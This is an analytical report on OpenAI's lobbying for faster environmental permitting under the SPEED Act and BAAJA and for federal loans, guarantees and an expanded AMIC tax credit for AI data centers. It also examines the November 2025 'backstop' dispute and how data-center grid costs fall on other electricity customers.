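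### The SPEED Act

In its September paper, OpenAI endorsed H.R. 4776, the SPEED Act, a bill meant to shorten NEPA reviews. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, and Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat, sponsored it. Under NEPA, an agency decides whether a project needs a review, how detailed it should be and which effects to study. Opponents can then challenge the result in court.

The bill would change each of these steps. An agency could accept a state or tribal review that met NEPA's requirements, and could reuse an earlier study of a project that was "substantially the same", according to Mondaq's *SPEED Act Passes House*. The agency would consider only effects with a reasonably close causal relationship to the project. For a power line to a data center, it would probably study the wetlands under the line but not the emissions of a distant gas plant that feeds it. The Congressional Western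 Caucus, which supported the bill, said it would also narrow judicial review and shorten the time to sue.

In the November letter to the House committee, Park emphasised clearer rules on when NEPA applies, less duplication between federal and state reviews, and more predictable timelines. These changes would help OpenAI plan and coordinate with utilities and local governments. Park did not mention the bill's heavily contested limits on lawsuits or identify any Stargate site that a NEPA review had delayed.

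Democrats on the House Natural Resources Committee called the bill a dangerous attempt to gut NEPA, the country's foundational environmental law. They argued that the law makes agencies "look before they leap", informs the public and helps prevent costly mistakes.

The House Republican Policy Committee replied that the bill would write much of a unanimous Supreme Court decision into statute. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on 29 May 2025, the justices held that NEPA is purely procedural and that agencies need not study separate projects remote in time and place. They also told lower courts not to substitute their judgment for the agency's. The committee's reply is a good answer to the charge that narrower reviews are radical, but it also weakens the case for that part of the bill, because agencies and courts already had to follow the ruling. The bill's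 shorter deadline for lawsuits and its acceptance of state reviews went beyond the ruling.

Supporters also pointed to cost. The House Natural Resources Committee (2025) cited an estimate that environmental analysis adds $4.2 million to the average project, a trivial amount for Stargate, whose first six sites average more than $60 billion each. Delay is the better argument, because reviews can outlast OpenAI's original four-year schedule for investing the full $500 billion. They often take five years or more, according to ABC News' *House is nearing passage of a bill to speed up reviews* (2026).

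The House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196 on 18 December 2025. Some conservatives wanted to go further. The House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 4776* (2025) lists three failed amendments, including one to exclude most emotional, aesthetic and recreational harm. Eleven Democrats voted for the bill, but *Still Missing Pieces* (2025), by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, predicts stiff opposition in the Senate from Sheldon Whitehouse, Martin Heinrich and Brian Schatz.

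### The law that Congress passed instead

The SPEED Act did not become law. In September 2026, Whitehouse and Heinrich joined two Republican senators in introducing a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate passed it 62–33 on 19 November (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). The House passed it 249–176 on 1 December, with 46 Democrats in favor (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026). Trump signed it two days later (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

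BAAJA contains much of what OpenAI liked in the SPEED Act. As introduced, it let agencies rely on equivalent state and tribal reviews and combine categorical exclusions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). It also gave agencies 180 days to revise their NEPA procedures. If the final text kept that deadline, the revisions are due around the start of June 2027.

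ABC News reported that the bill exempted projects with limited federal involvement from NEPA and generally required legal challenges within 150 days. House Democratic leaders said it "eliminates judicial review", which is an exaggeration if opponents still have 150 days to sue. Their objection that it undermines tribal sovereignty is harder to dismiss, since Geman found that several tribal groups still opposed the bill after changes meant to reassure them.

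BAAJA also expands federal authority over some interstate transmission lines, as Lehane had asked a year earlier. This part had unusually wide support. Even environmental groups that fought the bill considered its transmission reforms vital, according to *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026). The bill also requires data centers to pay for the grid upgrades they need, which OpenAI had promised in January 2026 to do.

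### Did OpenAI's requests make a difference?

Several government actions came before OpenAI's published request on the same subject, and others came after it.

| Government action | OpenAI's related request | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order on federal sites, 14 January 2025 | Letter on federal land, 7 May 2025 | Government |
| Trump's order on data-center permits, 23 July 2025 | Categorical exclusions, 7 May 2025 | OpenAI |
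| SPEED Act introduced, July 2025 | Endorsement, September 2025 | Congress |
| Energy Department's request to FERC, 23 October 2025 | Faster connection for flexible data centers, September 2025 | OpenAI |
| BAAJA's transmission provisions, December 2026 | Wider FERC siting power, 27 October 2025 | OpenAI |

The letter came after the decision, so it can't have caused it. But OpenAI could have influenced officials privately, because it was already discussing data-center power with them in September 2024, before it published either blueprint.

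OpenAI was rarely alone in its requests. Geman reported that renewable developers, manufacturers and the oil and gas industry all lobbied for BAAJA, and so many unions supported it that OpenAI's backing was hardly necessary. Oracle and Anthropic also reported lobbying on permitting in early 2026. In the summer of 2024, months before the Infrastructure Blueprint, the Senate energy committee advanced a bipartisan permitting bill that included wider federal siting power.

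Adoption of OpenAI's more distinctive ideas would be better evidence of its influence, because fewer others were asking for them. But neither executive order created AI Economic Zones or set a target of 100 GW a year, and none of BAAJA's seven titles is devoted to either. The government mostly adopted requests that other companies had also made. It might also reuse wording from Lehane's letter without crediting OpenAI, since the letter allowed this.

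## Requests for loans, guarantees and tax credits

Besides faster permits, which cost the Treasury little, OpenAI asked in 2025 for help that could cost the government a great deal, including loans, tax credits and promises to buy computing power. It made these requests in letters and policy papers. OpenAI selected no tax or finance issue code in its own lobbying report for the last quarter of 2025, when the requests became a public controversy.

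The forms of support differ mainly in who loses money when a project fails.

| Support | How it works | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitment (offtake) | The government promises to buy electricity or computing power | Investors, if the project never delivers; taxpayers, if it delivers something the government no longer needs |
| Loan | The government lends directly, often at a low rate | Taxpayers, for whatever the collateral doesn't cover |
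| Loan guarantee | A bank lends, and the government repays if the borrower can't | Taxpayers, up to the guaranteed share |
| Credit enhancement | Any arrangement that makes debt safer for lenders, including a guarantee | Taxpayers, up to the amount promised |
| Tax credit | The government returns part of the cost of an investment | Investors and lenders, though taxpayers have already paid for the credit |
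| Special electricity rate | A utility sets a separate price for large users | Other customers or the utility's shareholders, unless the user must keep paying |

"Backstop" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI used it for purchase commitments and credit enhancements in January 2025, and its finance chief used it for a guarantee that November.

### How the requests changed during 2025

In the Economic Blueprint, OpenAI asked for "federal backstops" for "high-value AI public works", because private markets alone might not pay for all the infrastructure AI needed. These works would count as "strategic national assets". The Blueprint's only example was new energy sources for data centers. OpenAI did not say whether a privately owned data center could be a public work, or whether the public would own any part of these assets.

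OpenAI estimated that $175 billion in global funds was already waiting for AI projects. These projects could still need federal support if investors were holding back because of the risk, but a backstop would then move some of that risk to taxpayers.

The 7 May letter to the Energy Department was much more specific. Park asked for low-interest loans, purchase guarantees and cost-sharing agreements to "shore up project balance sheets" on and off federal land. Under a proposed "AI Supercomputer loan facility", several agencies would pool their money as senior debt, so a developer could negotiate one set of terms instead of one for each agency. Senior lenders have the first claim on a failed project's assets, but AI chips lose value quickly and might fetch little in a forced sale.

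Park wanted this help to go to "newer entrants", which suits OpenAI better than Google or Meta, whose advertising profits can pay for data centers. The letter also included requests for electricity rates designed for large, steady users, full deductions for research costs, and 100 percent bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment in the first year of use.

By October OpenAI had shifted its emphasis to manufacturing. Lehane wanted grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers, especially in markets China was distorting, such as copper, electrical steel and rare earths. He wrote that direct funding could also cut delivery times for transformers and switchgear from years to months, and that federal loans and grants could help pay for transmission lines. He pointed to existing programs such as the Energy Department's Loan Programs Office, so part of this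 would need no new law. His main financial request for data centers themselves was a tax credit.

### What a 35 percent credit would be worth

Congress created the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit (AMIC) in 2022 to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. It originally covered 25 percent of the cost of qualifying property. In July 2025, Congress raised the rate to 35 percent for property that enters service after 2025, according to The Tax Adviser's *CHIPS Act final regs offer many taxpayer friendly provisions*, and IRS instructions give the same rate. Lehane wanted Congress to extend the credit to more of the chip supply chain and to grid components, AI server production and AI data centers.

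A company that places $10 billion of qualifying property in service in 2026 would receive a $3.5 billion credit, compared with $2.5 billion at the old rate. Data centers do not currently qualify because they do not make chips. The credit would be unusually useful to an unprofitable company because the law allows a cash payment to firms that owe too little tax to use it.

OpenAI might not claim the tax credit itself. Where a partner such as SB Energy owns the campus, the partner would receive the credit, and OpenAI would gain only if the partner charged it less.

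An extension could be very expensive. If all $500 billion of the original Stargate commitment qualified, the credit would come to $175 billion. That is an upper limit because some costs, such as land, would not qualify. But even a third of it would exceed the $52 billion that Representative Frank Pallone gave for the CHIPS Act's investment in American chip production, in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). State and local tax breaks would add to the total. Bloomberg's commentary *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* proposed that companies receiving federal incentives should at least have to disclose those tax breaks.

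A guarantee can cost taxpayers less than a tax credit. Suppose the developer of a $10 billion campus borrows $7 billion under a full federal guarantee and defaults, and the assets sell for $4 billion. The government pays the lenders the remaining $3 billion. If the campus succeeds, the guarantee costs nothing. A 35 percent credit costs $3.5 billion once the property is in service, whether or not the campus later succeeds. But guarantees are risky because a fall in demand for AI would probably make many projects default at once.

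### The backstop dispute of November 2025

On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in a Wall Street Journal interview that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance chips. She described "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", which would lower the cost of borrowing and increase the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's value that lenders will finance (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm*, 2025). If a guarantee raised that share from 60 to 80 percent, a buyer of $10 billion of chips would need $2 billion of its own money instead of $4 billion.

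The interviewer asked whether Friar meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and she replied, "Exactly." She also said that nothing was in the works with the White House.

Friar backed away from her remark late the same day, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Wheeler (2025), in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, quoted her revised statement that building industrial capacity requires the private sector and government "playing their part", which is general enough to include a guarantee.

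The next day, Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," in a post quoted in CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025). He said that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, but that governments could build and own computing capacity for their own purposes and could use loan guarantees to support American chip factories. OpenAI had discussed such guarantees with the government but had not formally applied for any financing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025).

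David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, ruled out a federal bailout the same day. He wrote that the country had at least five major companies developing frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place, according to a report published by the radio station WMBD. Unnamed officials then said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop (Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)).

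The tax request drew wide attention on 7 November, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) described Lehane's letter. Altman defended the credit as "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI" (Babu, *OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit*, 2025).

In a letter of 18 November 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, asked Sacks and Kratsios whether they had discussed or prepared a backstop and whether AI companies should receive the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit (AMIC). Sacks had not replied by 28 January 2026, when Warren (2026) sent Altman a longer list of questions. She asked whether OpenAI stood by the October letter, what it had told the government about guarantees for data centers, and whether it would share any gains from federal support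 with the public.

Warren's case has weak points. She calculated a gap of up to $300 billion between OpenAI's revenue and its $1.4 trillion in spending commitments, but she counted revenue only from 2028 to 2033 and left out both new investment and the company's other costs. She had also written in November that OpenAI wanted aid under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its data centers, but Lehane had suggested using that law for manufacturers and stocks of raw materials, which would help data centers only indirectly.

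### Testing Altman's denial

The denial is consistent with the October letter if "guarantees" has its usual financial meaning. Lehane wanted loans and guarantees for manufacturers, and a tax credit is not a guarantee. The distinction between factories and data centers also matters because a transformer factory can supply ordinary utilities and OpenAI's competitors, and Congress had already made domestic chip production a national goal. A guarantee on an OpenAI data center would mainly protect OpenAI, its partners and their lenders.

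Friar's phrase "chip investment" is less clear. It could mean factories, which would match Altman's exception, but she was explaining how a company could take on more debt, and Reuters understood her to mean the chips in OpenAI's data centers.

Lehane's AMIC request also blurs the distinction, because it explicitly included data centers. Altman defended it by citing chip factories, turbines, transformers and steel, and said that rebuilding these industries would help everyone. Those examples support a credit for manufacturers but do little to justify one for data centers.

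The main problem with Altman's statement is the May letter, in which Park asked for low-interest loans and purchase guarantees for "AI supercomputer hubs", which are data centers. It would be a weak defence for OpenAI to answer that a purchase guarantee is not a loan guarantee and that Park never requested a loan guarantee for a data center by name. If a borrower defaults on a direct federal loan, taxpayers can lose as much as they would under a full guarantee of the same debt. OpenAI may have changed its position by November, but Altman's statement is misleading about what the company had asked taxpayers to do for data centers earlier that year.

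### Who pays for the grid

The public can also support data centers through electricity bills. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) reviews nearly 50 state proceedings on data-center rates. A state commission approves the total revenue a utility may collect and the utility's plan for dividing that total among groups of customers. If data centers pay less than it costs to serve them, other customers pay more.

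Martin and Peskoe identified several ways a data center's energy costs can shift to other customers. A utility can give a data center a discount in a confidential contract. Federal and state regulators divide transmission costs by different methods, so other customers can end up paying part of the cost of a line built for one customer. A data center beside an existing power plant may avoid some grid charges.

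The flexibility that OpenAI offers can also shift costs to other customers. Suppose a utility divides $100 million of grid costs among customers by their share of demand in the busiest hour. A data center uses 300 MW in that hour and everyone else uses 700 MW, so the data center pays $30 million. If it cuts its use to 100 MW for that hour, it pays one eighth of the total, or $12.5 million, and everyone else's bill rises from $70 million to $87.5 million. Martin and Peskoe accept that such cuts can lower power prices, and they want new data centers to commit to flexible operation that reduces costs for the whole system.

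Utilities reply that their contracts keep data-center costs off other customers' bills. A large new customer can also lower those bills by paying part of the grid's fixed costs, an argument OpenAI makes about its Michigan site. Martin and Peskoe are sceptical of the utilities' claim and consider it almost impossible to verify, because the contracts are often secret and experts disagree about how to allocate costs. For the same reasons, it is hard to prove or measure a subsidy to a particular data center.

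Park's request for special rates was not necessarily a request for a subsidy, because large users need less local wiring for each unit of electricity, which can justify a lower price. Martin and Peskoe themselves prefer standard published rates for data centers to individual contracts. The most important term of any such rate is whether a data center must keep paying for equipment built for it if it uses less power than planned or closes early. The Energy Department could not have granted most such rates, since states regulate what utilities charge retail customers.

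Both parties were worried about bills. Pallone had told the April 2025 House hearing that consumers should not bear the cost of infrastructure that private companies made necessary. Trump later warned that Americans should not "pick up the tab" for data centers' energy use, according to *OpenAI pledges to cover energy costs as Stargate project expands*. In OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026), published that January, the company promised to pay its own way so that its operations would not raise local electricity prices. The arrangements vary by site:

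- In Wisconsin, OpenAI's development partners would cover all of the investment in power infrastructure through a dedicated rate, which was still a proposal at the time.
- In Michigan, the utility DTE would use its existing resources, and the project would pay for a new battery.
- In Milam County, Texas, SB Energy planned to build generation and storage for most of the campus's power.

The Wisconsin plan is the most reassuring of these, because regulators can enforce an approved rate. The Michigan plan leaves more doubt, because a 1.4 GW campus is a heavy new load for existing plants and a battery stores electricity without generating any. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details were unclear. For instance, OpenAI did not say who would pay the remaining cost of grid equipment if a campus closed early. BAAJA now makes paying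 for necessary grid upgrades a legal duty.

### Results by December 2026

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Full deductions for research costs and equipment | Granted in the July 2025 tax law, for domestic research and most equipment |
| Federal loans or guarantees for data centers | Officials ruled out a backstop in November 2025; no AI Supercomputer loan facility is known |
| AMIC for data centers, servers and grid parts | Not granted |
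| Loans and grants for manufacturers and power lines | Pending; no award is known to have resulted from OpenAI's letter |
| Purchase commitments for computing power | Pending; no commitment to a Stargate site is known |
| Special electricity rates | Left largely to states and utilities |

The one clear success owed little to OpenAI, because the deductions apply across American business and many companies wanted them.

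Little time remains to act on the AMIC request. The credit does not cover property whose construction begins after 31 December 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code*. Lehane had praised the administration for "extending" the credit, but the July 2025 law raised the rate without changing that deadline. To help campuses begun in 2027 or later, Congress would have to move the deadline as well as make data centers eligible.

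SEMI, the chip industry's trade group, has urged Congress to extend the CHIPS Act tax credit, Read reported in *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill*. Michel (2026) argued in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the credit already subsidises the AI buildout and that Congress should let it expire. OpenAI may benefit without any change in the law if chipmakers pass on some of their savings.

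The federal government still financed power for data centers after the administration refused a backstop. It backed a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to supply Microsoft's data centers, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*. The loan is close to the example OpenAI gave in the Economic Blueprint, although it benefited a power company and Microsoft rather than OpenAI.
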